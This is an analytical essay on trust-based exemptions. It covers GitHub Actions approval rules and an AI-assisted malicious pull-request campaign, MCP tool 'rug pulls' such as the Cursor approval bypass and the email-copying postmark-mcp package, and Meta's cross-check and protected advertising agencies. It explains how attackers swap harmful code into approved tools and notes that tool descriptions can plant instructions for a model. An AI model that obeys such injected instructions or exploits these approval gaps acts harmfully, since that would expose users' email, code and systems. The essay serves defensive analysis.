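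An attacker exploited this repeatedly in spring 2026, using what appeared to be AI-generated code adapted to each project. *Six Accounts, One Actor*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, traces more than 500 malicious pull requests to one attacker with six accounts. The attacker created the last account on 2 April, sent its first malicious pull request two minutes later and opened more than 475 within 26 hours. Much of the harmful code was in ordinary build and test files, so the 2021 proposal to check only pull requests that changed workflows and scripts could have missed it.

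Fewer than 10% of the roughly 450 attempts that Wiz analysed succeeded. Most of the successes were against small hobby projects, but the attacker also compromised two published software packages. Wiz credits several measures with protecting larger targets, including approval for first-time contributors and limits on who could start a workflow and which file changes would start one. It does not say how much each measure contributed. GitHub's built-in approval does not cover this trigger, so projects may have built some of the approval steps that Wiz credits themselves.

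The campaign is still decent evidence that checks on newcomers stop attackers who make no effort to look established, but weaker evidence about what such attackers will do next. A program that can write hundreds of tailored pull requests in a day could presumably also find and correct hundreds of typos, and the attacker would then only have to wait for maintainers to accept the corrections.

In June 2026 GitHub changed the standard component that fetches code into a workflow. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), newer versions block common set-ups in which a privileged workflow would fetch an outsider's unreviewed code. They do not block every way of fetching such code, and projects can switch the protection off.

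GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) goes further. From 2 December, the trigger no longer works in public repositories unless an administrator allows it. GitHub had planned the change for 2 November but postponed it by a month, with two trial blocks of two hours each so that projects could find out what would break. Private repositories are unaffected.

### New selection rules in 2026

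GitHub's other changes in 2026 moved away from using a contributor's newness to decide when approval is needed. One concerned Copilot, its AI coding agent, which can write changes and open pull requests by itself. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so by default a person must approve before workflows run on its work. In March, GitHub added an option for repository administrators to remove that step, described in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*. GitHub acknowledged the security risk but said that waiting for approval slows the agent down, since nobody can see whether its code passes the tests until a person approves the workflows.

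By default, a person checks all of Copilot's work before it runs, however much of its earlier work the project has accepted. An administrator can turn on an option that exempts all of its work from this check. An agent's past contributions would be a poor basis for the exemption, because different people give it instructions and prompt injection can alter what it writes, so its record is a poor guide to its next change. An administrator at least grants the exemption deliberately, and can limit it to repositories where a bad run would do little harm.

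In June, GitHub introduced controls that apply to people who already have write access to a project. These people could always start workflows, and an attacker who took over one of their accounts could rewrite a workflow and then run it. Administrators can now list who may trigger workflows and which events may do so. GitHub checks the list before each run and blocks any run it doesn't allow. A project can therefore let someone contribute code directly without also letting them run workflows.

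Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that the controls became generally available on 17 September. By then administrators could also apply them to individual workflows, for example by letting only a few named people run the one that publishes the software while everyone can still run the tests. Some customers can first use a trial mode that records which runs the rules would have blocked. This record shows how much legitimate work a rule would interrupt, but not how many attacks would come from people the rule allows.

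People on the list stay exempt, and so does anyone who takes over their accounts. If an administrator has not set a rule about who can start workflows, everyone with write access still can. A short list makes it less likely that a stolen account is exempt, but it does not detect misuse of the accounts on it.

Since 28 July, when GitHub identifies a workflow run in a public repository as potentially malicious, it automatically holds the run until someone with write access approves it. Projects do not have to configure anything. GitHub made the change because attackers had been using stolen credentials to add malicious workflows to projects. These workflows appeared to come from established members, so a rule that checks only new contributors would miss them.

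Here GitHub requires approval when the run itself looks suspicious, and a long history with the project does not guarantee an exemption. Other runs go ahead as before, as do all runs in private repositories. Someone must give the approval while logged in to the website, whereas in 2021 GitHub let programs approve newcomers' runs through an API. This presumably makes it harder for an attacker who has stolen only an access token to approve their own run.

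TechRepublic points out that GitHub has not disclosed which signals it uses, where it sets the threshold or how many false alarms it expects. Keeping the signals secret makes them harder to evade, but attackers can still see whether GitHub held a run, much as a terrorist group could see which of its members airport staff pulled aside. The secrecy also means maintainers don't have a false positive rate to help them judge how seriously to take each hold.

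## AI tools approved once and changed later

GitHub's approval rule for first-time contributors exempts a person after one accepted change. AI assistants often ask for approval in a similar way when a user connects a new tool, but somebody else can rewrite the tool later. The approval may still apply even if the change makes it harmful.

### How assistants connect to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI assistants use outside tools such as email accounts, databases and file systems. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and the major AI developers have since adopted it. A developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. The server may run on the user's computer, often as a package from a public library, or on the developer's machines, where the assistant reaches it over the internet. Either way, the server sends the assistant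 a list giving each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts, such as an email's recipient, subject and text. The model reads the list and decides when to call each tool.

A tool can do whatever its code and the user's access rights allow. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) therefore requires an assistant to get the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool, though the protocol cannot enforce this. Asking before every call would interrupt the user constantly, so assistants commonly ask once and remember the answer. After that, nothing the tool does is checked. If the provider maliciously alters the tool after the user has approved it, security researchers call this a "rug pull". *ETDI* (2025) proposes to address the problem with signed tool definitions.

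### The Cursor flaw

In Cursor, a code editor built for programming with AI, a project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name and a command that Cursor runs to start the server. Cursor asked for approval the first time a user opened a project with a new entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor then remembered only the entry's name. Someone who could edit the file could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless command, then put a different command under the same name. Cursor would run the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project.

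Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. The official record of the flaw appeared on 1 August, and Check Point published its account on 5 August. Cursor's release notes did not specifically mention the problem, so Check Point tested the new version. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up the approval prompt again, and the change takes effect only if the user accepts it.

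The CVE Program's record *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation as of 4 August. The attacker needed write access to the shared project or to the victim's computer, which a stranger could get by stealing a colleague's account. Someone with that access could also hide harmful code in the project itself. A colleague might read that code before running it, whereas Cursor ran the altered command as soon as the colleague opened the project.

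The fix covers only the configuration text. If an entry starts a script or names a package without a version, the script or package can change while the entry stays the same.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a company that delivers email for other businesses. In 2025 it offered an MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Somebody unconnected with the company copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. After fifteen harmless versions, version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of outgoing emails to the package's author. The security firm Koi reported this on 25 September. The author deleted the package after Koi contacted them, but already installed copies kept working.

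Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) includes the code of version 1.0.18. The added line is in the function that sends ordinary emails but not in the one that sends emails from templates, so Koi exaggerated slightly when it said the package copied every email. A user who compared the tool's definition before and after the change would have found the same name, description and arguments.

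Accounts of the case differ on how long the author spent building trust. Koi described a pattern in which a tool is legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, while Postmark wrote that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions". The package record shows that all fifteen versions were released within about two days. Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp v1.0.9* and *postmark-mcp v1.0.18* date those versions to eleven and nine days before the company's malware report, which fits Snyk's dates. According to The Hacker News, version 1.0.16 also came out on 17 September, so the harmful code was available for about eight days before Koi's report.

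The number of clean versions proves very little, because the author decides how many to publish. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who published 428 harmless versions of another npm package, ambar-src, in two hours in February 2026, then added malicious code three days later. Several months of clean releases would be somewhat better evidence, since they would take an attacker longer and give other people a chance to examine the code. The postmark-mcp author also gained trust by using the name of Postmark's own project.

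The Hacker News gives the package's total downloads as 1,643, which is consistent with Koi's figure of 1,500 a week. Koi guessed the scale of the damage by assuming that a fifth of the weekly downloads, or 300 organisations, were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* then changed the 1,500 downloads to 15,000 users but kept the 300 organisations, although a fifth of 15,000 is 3,000.

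Even 300 organisations is probably too many. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the download counts include mirrors and robots that fetch every package for analysis. Tenable published test packages that nobody had a reason to use, and each new version drew between about 135 and 160 downloads. If all 19 versions of postmark-mcp from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 were published, they averaged about 86 downloads per version. There may have been fewer robots in 2025 than in 2026, when Tenable ran its test, but automated downloads could account for the entire total. Nobody has published a count of actual victims.

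### How often approved tools change

Tools change often, so it would be a burden if assistants asked for approval again after every change. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or internet address. More worryingly, 370 of the 8,900 (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Some may simply have changed hosting provider, but a hijacked server could show the same change.

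The registry does not record tool definitions, so Kraishan could not measure changes to the tools themselves. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents cope with such changes, reports that in the latest versions of the servers it covers, 32.5% of the original tools had been modified and another 22.1% deprecated.

In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) surveyed eight products that connect to or scan MCP servers. They found none that asked for new approval when a tool began to accept a wider range of inputs, though they could not determine the behaviour of two. One of their examples is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.35 added an argument that lets the agent choose which shell (the program that interprets a command) to use. Every old call still worked, so the update looked compatible, but a user's rule about which commands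 are safe in one shell might not hold in another.

### Tying approval to content

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a text or file, and in practice any change to the content produces a different code. An assistant can store the hash of what the user approved, recalculate it before later use, and ask for approval again if the two differ. This check misses changes to anything the assistant doesn't hash.

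A hash of the configuration entry would have detected the swapped command in Cursor. A hash of the tool definitions detects new arguments and rewritten descriptions, but it would have missed the change to postmark-mcp. A hash of the package's whole code would have detected that change, but it would also have flagged every harmless update. Computing it requires a copy of the code, which an assistant does not have when the server runs on someone else's machines. More than a third of the version records that Kraishan collected list such a remote server. Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change its tool descriptions at any time, without the user installing anything.

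Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), tool lists no longer vary between connections. This should make it easier to compare an approved list with later ones, but it does not require the operator to keep the list the same.

Ameur and colleagues also counted how many prompts different rules would cause. They used 565 updates to 39 server packages, released between January 2025 and September 2026.

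| When the assistant asks again about an existing tool | Prompts over 565 updates |
|---|---|
| Any change to its description or schema | 2,004 |
| Any change to its schema | 1,197 |
| A schema change that could let the agent do something new | 645 |
| A schema change that stops old calls from working | 617 |

Every rule also triggers 907 prompts for entirely new tools. The rule that covers only broken calls triggers almost as many prompts as the one above it, yet it triggered none for 412 changes that widened the inputs a tool accepts. At least 76 of these changes added or widened an argument that matters for security, such as where to send data.

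The 645-prompt rule, which Ameur and colleagues propose, therefore looks like the best of the four for changes to arguments. But it ignores changes to descriptions, which an attacker can use to plant instructions for the model. In a staged test, a server that changed its behaviour without changing its schema got past every rule, as postmark-mcp would have.

Under the strictest rule, the official servers caused about one prompt for every three updates, while third-party servers caused more than eight per update. A single update can change dozens of tools, as when a server for automating mobile phones added the same two arguments to 37 of them. If an assistant grouped all the changes in an update into one prompt, it would ask about existing tools at most 565 times.

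### What frequent prompts do to attention

Asking again helps only if the user reads the prompt. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and the company's usage data are consistent with this. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. The comparison is imprecise because people may reject a plan for being unhelpful rather than unsafe, but it suggests that they do read some requests. In addition, 62% of users have avoided some permission prompts by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands or using a mode that skips permissions, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

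Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The experiment is stronger evidence of carelessness, because every tester saw a command that anyone paying attention should have refused.

A rule that prompts users less often can therefore stop more attacks. Suppose one rule prompts users about every harmful change, but they see so many prompts that they stop only 5% of those changes, the testers' rate late in a session. Another rule prompts users about 60% of harmful changes, and they stop 17% of the ones they see, the testers' rate early in a session. The second rule stops about 10% of all harmful changes, twice as many as the first. Real users might do worse under both rules, because a line in a software update is harder to judge than a plainly dangerous command.

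A user who installed the first version of postmark-mcp and approved each update by its hash would have seen up to fifteen prompts for harmless updates in two days, then a similar prompt for the harmful one. Showing the changed line would have helped a user who could read code. A program can also compare each new version with the last, however many there are. Koi says its product flagged the package because the package's behaviour had changed, though Koi has a commercial interest in presenting the case this way.

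### Pinning versions and checking publishers

Pinning means installing one exact version and keeping it until somebody deliberately changes the setting. Users see no prompts between upgrades. It would have protected anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 or earlier, but not anyone who first installed the package after the change.

Pinned software also misses improvements. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. If an agent creates a repository without specifying who can see it, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private, so a user pinned to 1.3.0 keeps the riskier default.

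Tenable recommends waiting three or four days before installing any new version, because researchers usually find malicious packages within a couple of days. That wait would have been too short for postmark-mcp, which went unreported for eight days. Security professionals interviewed by ReversingLabs disagreed about the approach. James Shank of Expel said that waiting only slows an attack down. He would be right if researchers learned of malicious packages only from victims, but automated scanners examine new versions as soon as they appear. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security argued that delaying updates often creates more risk than it prevents, because most updates are legitimate and known vulnerabilities are a more common danger than malicious updates. A company could exempt urgent security fixes from the wait, but attackers could then label a malicious version an urgent fix.

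Signatures show who published a tool. Two malicious packages from mid-2026 show why that matters. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes one that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026) describes another, mcp-server-pg, that collected identity and configuration files from people's computers. Both ran their harmful code during installation, before an assistant could show the user any tools to approve. Installing only packages signed by a known publisher would block imitations like the first.

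Signatures offer less protection when an attacker takes over a genuine publisher. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) records that a self-spreading program compromised the real MCP server of Postman, a maker of software development tools, in November 2025. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* describes a 2026 campaign in which malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements about where and how a package was built. The attackers used a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub credential on 1 June, after it had been on underground markets for about seven weeks.

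### Expiry and limits

An assistant can also let each approval expire after a set time. Someone with 20 tools and a 30-day limit would see about 240 prompts a year even if nothing changed. No approval of postmark-mcp could have expired before Koi exposed the package, because it had been on npm for only about ten days. People who still had it installed would have seen a prompt later, when their approval expired. Expiry is more useful against a change that goes unnoticed for months.

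*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked an MCP registry for 89 days, recommends tying approval to content and periodically re-checking every server. It found that selecting servers to re-check based on how often they had changed left out too many. A program could run the periodic checks and involve the user only when it found a difference.

Limiting what an approved tool may do reduces the damage when every earlier check fails. A sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network, could have contained the commands in the Cursor attack. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability must be configured and any tool that needs network access breaks the isolation.

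An email tool needs network access, and postmark-mcp sent its stolen copies through Postmark's own service. Snyk advised blocking the author's domain on the company network, but that alone would not have stopped the copies, because Postmark's machines delivered them. Restricting which recipients the agent could enter would also have failed, because postmark-mcp added the extra address after receiving the agent's request. The email service would have had to reject recipients outside an approved list. That is practical for a tool that emails only staff, but not for one that emails new customers every day.

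| Remedy | Swapped command in Cursor | Harmful update to postmark-mcp | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the configuration entry | Asks again | Missed if the entry does not fix a version | One per edit |
| Hash of the tool definitions | Missed, because the command runs before the server lists its tools | Missed | Up to 2,004 over 565 updates |
| Hash of the package's code | Missed | Asks again | One per update |
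| Asking only when a tool accepts more | Missed | Missed | 645 over 565 updates |
| Pinned version | Missed | Protects users who pinned a clean version | None until an upgrade |
| Expiry after 30 days | Asks at the next expiry | Asks only after the package's exposure | One per tool every 30 days |
| Limits on the tool | A sandbox could contain the damage | Stopped only by a limit at the email service | When a task runs into a limit |

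For software on the user's own computer, hashing both the configuration entry and the package would have triggered a prompt in both incidents. An automated comparison of versions could then flag the changes a person needs to see. Users can't hash a remote server's code or pin its version, so limits on what the tool can do matter more. A company that connects its email to a remote server should decide what the tool may send, and to whom, assuming that the operator could change the tool the next day.

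## Meta's protected users and advertising partners

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has exempted some users and advertisers from immediate enforcement of its rules because of their standing or the business they bring, whereas an AI assistant exempts a tool because its user once approved it. Meta's systems still check what these accounts publish. Meta usually removes an ordinary user's post as soon as a check flags it, but it leaves a protected user's flagged post up until somebody has reviewed it again, which can take days.

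Meta has run two exemptions of this kind. One, called cross-check, covers listed users such as politicians, celebrities, news outlets and large companies. The other covers advertisements placed through certain agencies, some of which have rented out their protection to strangers.

### Why Meta reviews some posts again

In 2022 Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, such as removing a post or covering it with a warning screen, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, pointed out that even a hypothetical accuracy of 99% would mean a million errors a day. Errors include leaving harmful posts up and taking harmless ones down.

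Cross-check addresses only mistaken removals. Meta's examples include journalists who lose posts about armed groups in a war zone, and patients who lose photographs taken after breast surgery. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* explains that the cross-check list also includes high-value advertisers, partly "to protect revenue". The system dates from 2013, and until September 2020 most employees could add a user to the list. By October 2021 it covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups.

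The *Wall Street Journal* brought cross-check to wide attention in September 2021, using documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. The Board found that Meta ranked listed users partly by the seniority of the executive who would have to handle the complaint if Meta removed their content by mistake. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but supplied 42% of the posts that received the special review for listed users. The Board concluded that the programme appeared to serve business concerns more directly than human rights.

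### The stages of review

At the time of the Board's opinion, a listed user's post could go through five stages:

1. Software or a moderator flagged the post as breaking a rule. For most users, Meta would act at this point.
2. A regional team that knew the country and usually the language reviewed it.
3. A central group, the Early Response Team, reviewed it again and could apply exceptions, for example for newsworthy posts. This was the first stage at which Meta could remove the post.
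4. In difficult cases, the Early Response Team consulted policy, legal and communications staff.
5. In rare cases, senior leaders decided.

If a reviewer at any stage found that the post broke no rule, the process ended and the post stayed up. A post was therefore removed only if reviewers found a violation at every stage it reached.

Suppose that each reviewer after the first flag misjudges 10% of harmless posts and 10% of violating posts, and that the reviewers' errors are independent.

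| How the reviewers decide | Violating posts wrongly kept | Harmless posts wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two must agree to remove | 19% | 1% |
| Four must agree to remove | 34% | 0.01% |
| The majority of three decides | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The second row corresponds to the shortest route to removal in cross-check, and the third to the longest. Both prevent nearly all mistaken removals but also leave up more posts that break the rules. Reviewers tend to make the same mistakes about the same post, so the differences would be smaller in practice. But their direction fits Meta's statement to the Board that it preferred to enforce too little on these posts because of "the perception of censorship".

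In 2021 Meta added a second route, General Secondary Review, that did not depend on a list. An algorithm chose among flagged posts from all users, based on factors such as the likelihood of a mistake, the topic, the expected audience and the poster's identity. Reviewers turned to these posts only if they had time left after reviewing listed users' posts. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision. Listed users' posts had no such time limit.

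### What the delays and reversals mean

Meta aimed to finish the regional team's review within 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was, but a final decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for Afghanistan and Syria, and the longest case took 222 days. The overall average seems low compared with these country averages. If posts from the United States and Canada made up 42% of the total and took 12 days each, the overall average would reach five days even if Meta had decided every other case instantly. The figures may cover different periods.

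The overturn rate is the share of flagged posts that reviewers ultimately found acceptable. For listed users, it ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. At 90%, cross-check saved 900 of every 1,000 flagged posts from removal and left 100 violating posts up while they waited for a decision. At 30%, it saved 300 and left 700 up.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the harm each kind of error does. Let *v* be the overturn rate, *b* the harm of removing an acceptable post, and *c* the harm of leaving a violating post up during the wait. If the reviewers' final decisions are correct, the exemption does more good than harm when

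*vb* > (1 − *v*)*c*.

At an overturn rate of 90%, the exemption is worthwhile unless leaving up a violating post does more than nine times as much harm as a mistaken removal. At 30%, it is worthwhile only if a mistaken removal does more than 2.3 times as much harm as leaving up a violating post. The exemption could therefore be justified for some kinds of post, or in some months, but not others.

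A few posts can also account for much of the harm. The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent. According to press reports that the Oversight Board cites, the post stayed up for more than a day and was seen 56 million times. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It removed the post but did not disable Neymar's account, though it acknowledged that disabling the account was the normal penalty.

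Most people who see a post do so soon after it appears, so even a review that takes one day instead of five can come too late. Hiding the most serious posts while they await review limits the harm more, but it also hides some posts that turn out to be acceptable.

Meta described the overturn rate to the Board as cross-check's "efficacy rate". A high rate suggested the first check had made many mistakes, but reviewers who cleared everything would also have scored 100%. The Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more or less accurate than ordinary ones. Meta could have compared their accuracy by asking experienced reviewers to judge a sample of both again, without telling them which was which.

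The figures also cast doubt on giving listed users priority. In General Secondary Review, the overturn rate was about 80% in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. When the rate for listed users was only 30%, reviewing 100 of their posts would have saved 30 acceptable ones. Reviewing 100 posts from the general queue would have saved 70 or 80, if its rate was also between 70% and 80% at the time. Many posts in that queue ran out of time before anyone reviewed them, and most of these were probably acceptable too.

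### Technical corrections

Meta also had a stronger exemption, which it called "technical corrections". These automatically blocked a particular kind of enforcement against a particular account, with no further review. Meta's example is a reputable publisher whose frequent posting a classifier flags as spam. The correction stops Meta from penalising the publisher for spam, but Meta's other rules still apply. Meta applied about a thousand corrections a day, mostly for spam, inauthentic behaviour and impersonation.

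An exemption this narrow is reasonable. The publisher's identity helps explain why the classifier is wrong about its posting rate, but it would not excuse a threat of violence. Narrow exemptions become dangerous when they accumulate on the same account. Meta admitted to the Oversight Board that different teams had given the same accounts different corrections, which together shielded some of them from many kinds of enforcement. Nobody had intended such broad exemptions, and a team that reviewed only its own corrections would not have noticed them.

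The Board recommended that Meta ban technical corrections for serious violations and audit every enforcement action the corrections blocked. It argued that Meta could handle the volume, a thousand actions a day. At two minutes each, the audits would take about 33 hours a day, which would require roughly four or five full-time reviewers.

### What the Board recommended and what Meta changed

The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to:

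- separate people protected for human rights reasons from those protected for commercial ones, and publish the criteria for both
- let eligible users apply for protection, and withdraw it from commercial users who often broke the rules
- hide or remove the most serious flagged posts while they awaited review
- employ enough reviewers to clear the backlog
- publicly mark protected politicians, businesses and media accounts, and publish figures on delays and errors.

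Meta agreed to implement 11 recommendations fully and 15 partly, declined five, and said it would assess the feasibility of the last. It said it already removed some extremely serious posts before the extra review. It refused to mark protected accounts or let users apply for protection, saying this would help people trying to take over accounts or game the system. The Board had considered the risk of account takeovers and thought better account security could manage it. It also noted that many people already assumed high-profile accounts were on the list, so secrecy protects less than Meta's answer implies.

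Meta also declined to remove users from the list solely because of how many violations they had. It would use violations to decide whose listing to review sooner, and its ordinary strikes and account bans would still apply. Cross-check weakens this safeguard, because a strike that would lead to a ban also triggers a cross-check review. Meta argued that a user with past violations may still be at high risk of a mistaken removal. That is true of a war reporter whose footage resembles propaganda, but the argument is less persuasive for a business that keeps breaking advertising rules.

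By mid-2023 Meta had cleared the backlog, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. It had also cut the technical corrections list by 55%. The Hill's *Meta cuts list of users exempt from content moderation in half* describes the cut as if it applied to cross-check as a whole. The Hill also reports that decision times fell by 96% for 90% of the reviews created in the first half of 2023. If reviews had originally taken five days, most would now have taken about five hours. But the figure leaves out a tenth of the cases, which could include the slowest.

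Meta kept the list-based part of cross-check but renamed it in April 2024. Users can now ask to leave the list, although Meta won't confirm whether they were ever on it. In March 2025, Meta staff consulted the Board about covering more users. Turner (2025) explains in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta responded by investing more in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority. It assigns more reviewers to posts that could spread widely or do more harm. In the table above, a majority of three reduces both kinds of error, while the cross-check stages reduce one and increase the other.

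The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* credits Meta with having addressed bias in cross-check. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, Meta still described its work on the recommendations as "ongoing". Meta had declined to publish how many people saw violating posts during the extra review, so outsiders cannot calculate the harm the exemption now causes. According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), by March 2026 the Board was preparing its first review of how Meta disables accounts, the penalty that Neymar avoided.

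### Advertising agencies with special protection

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. Meta sells most of these advertisements through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of about 10%. Reuters' *Meta tolerates rampant ad fraud from China to safeguard billions in revenue*, published in December 2025 and based on internal documents, reports that Meta also protected the agencies' accounts. When software flagged one of their advertisements, the advertisement kept running until a person reviewed it. That could take days, and sometimes nobody reviewed it. Meta's staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

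Cross-check and the agencies' protection both delay enforcement, but the protection Meta granted to a large agency could also benefit advertisers Meta had never dealt with. The large agencies let smaller ones use their accounts, and the smaller ones sold access to these advertisers.

Horwitz (2025), one of the Reuters reporters, tested this by creating advertisements that promised a return of 10% a week. He used his real name and told three small agencies that he intended to break Meta's rules. Each set up an account for a fee of $30 or less and a share of his spending. Meta listed two of the three in its directory of "trusted experts". The advertisements began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people. Dozens of people enquired, and Horwitz told them that the offer was a test.

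The experiment shows that a stranger could rent a partner's account cheaply and openly. It is weaker evidence that the partner's protection kept the advertisements up. In an early test without an agency, Horwitz found that Meta shut down flagged advertisements immediately, but he does not report whether Meta's software ever flagged the ones he ran through the agencies. If the software missed them, they might have run from an ordinary account too.

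Renting differs from the other ways into exempt traffic because the account's owner cooperates, so better passwords would not prevent it. An agency that rents out its account also has a financial reason not to report it, unlike the owner of a hijacked account. Horwitz could not target people in Taiwan or Singapore, where the law requires advertisers to verify their identity. That check is harder to get around with a rented account because it applies to the person behind the advertisement. Forged documents might still get around it, and Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the Chinese market, found that advertisers were using AI to produce them.

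### Whether abuse was concentrated among partners

In May 2025, during a rise in violations, Meta's staff examined a sample of Chinese advertisements. They found that 800 accounts had spent $28 million in the previous month on advertisements that broke Meta's rules. More than 75% of that spending came from accounts with partner protection.

This sounds like strong evidence that abuse was concentrated in protected accounts, but it depends on how much of all spending those accounts handled. Let *s* be their share of all comparable spending. If they produced exactly three quarters of the violating spending, then

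violation rate in protected accounts ÷ violation rate elsewhere = (0.75/*s*) ÷ (0.25/(1 − *s*)) = 3(1 − *s*)/*s*.

| Protected accounts' share of all spending (*s*) | Their violation rate compared with other accounts |
|---|---|
| 50% | Three times as high |
| 60% | Twice as high |
| 75% | The same |
| 90% | One third as high |

Reuters reports only that Meta sold "most" of its Chinese advertising through the 11 agencies, which is consistent with every row except the first. Even an exact share might mislead, because it would include spending by the retailers Shein and Temu, which Meta did not consider a source of the fraud. Together they spent about $17 million a day in mid-2024, equivalent to about a third of Meta's Chinese revenue that year. A fair comparison would leave them out, which could raise or lower *s*, depending on whether they bought through protected accounts.

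The sample was also small compared with the problem. Meta estimated in mid-2025 that banned advertisements made up about 16% of its Chinese revenue. At 2024 revenue levels, that would be roughly $245 million a month, about nine times the spending in the sample. Reuters does not explain how staff chose the accounts.

A higher violation rate among partners would not necessarily mean that they attracted more fraudsters either, because protected advertisements stay up longer after software flags them, so more money can be spent on each one. The protection could also do harm even if the rates were the same, by keeping up advertisements that Meta would have removed at once from other accounts.

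Another of Meta's figures is more informative because it includes the total. In late 2024, agencies Meta had newly verified were bringing in $240 million a year in advertising, half of which broke the rules. Across all Chinese advertising, that share had fallen to 9% by then. Meta had evidently trusted these new agencies too readily, although their record is weak evidence about the 11 large ones.

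### Meta's reply and its action in 2026

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the numbers in the May document were not final and that Meta had removed "many dozens" of accounts as a result of the review. Stone gave no corrected figures. He also said that over 18 months Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million advertisements from its Chinese partners, usually before anyone saw them. That count shows that partners did not escape enforcement altogether, but the share Meta caught can't be calculated without knowing how many advertisements got through.

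Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, gives two more of Meta's figures: user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 15 months, and Meta had proactively detected more than 99% of the resellers' fraudulent accounts. The second figure covers only accounts that Meta eventually found. The decline in reports is better evidence of improvement, but it is a worldwide figure that does not separate out protected agencies.

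Shortly before Reuters published its findings, Meta took down its partner directory and began reviewing the programme. Meta (2026) announced in February that it had sent cease and desist letters to eight former Business Partners. Their services included bogus help with restoring banned accounts and "renting access to trusted accounts" so that clients could evade enforcement. Meta threatened further legal action if they did not stop, and said it was improving how it vets partners.

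Stricter vetting might exclude agencies that openly offer to break the rules, as some did on their own websites, but it would do less about agencies that start renting out their accounts after they pass. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam advertising in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026). The county's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) alleges that scam advertisers could turn to more than 2,000 Business Partners for help. That figure is the size of the whole programme, and the number of partners that rented out accounts is unknown.

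### A flawed rule or reluctance to enforce it

Some of the problem would remain even if Meta did not care about the revenue. The protection belonged to an agency, which could share it with advertisers Meta had not vetted. Flagged advertisements kept running while they waited for review, and a fraudster who lost one account could move to another. In May 2025, Meta's staff predicted that if they closed the worst accounts, the revenue would probably return through others.

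But Meta also chose not to act on some of what it knew. When an employee asked whether it would punish the partners behind the violating accounts, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the violating spending in the sample. Even then, staff wanted to make sure that colleagues responsible for advertising growth would not object. People had already confirmed the violations, so a better rule for choosing what to check would not have changed the decision.

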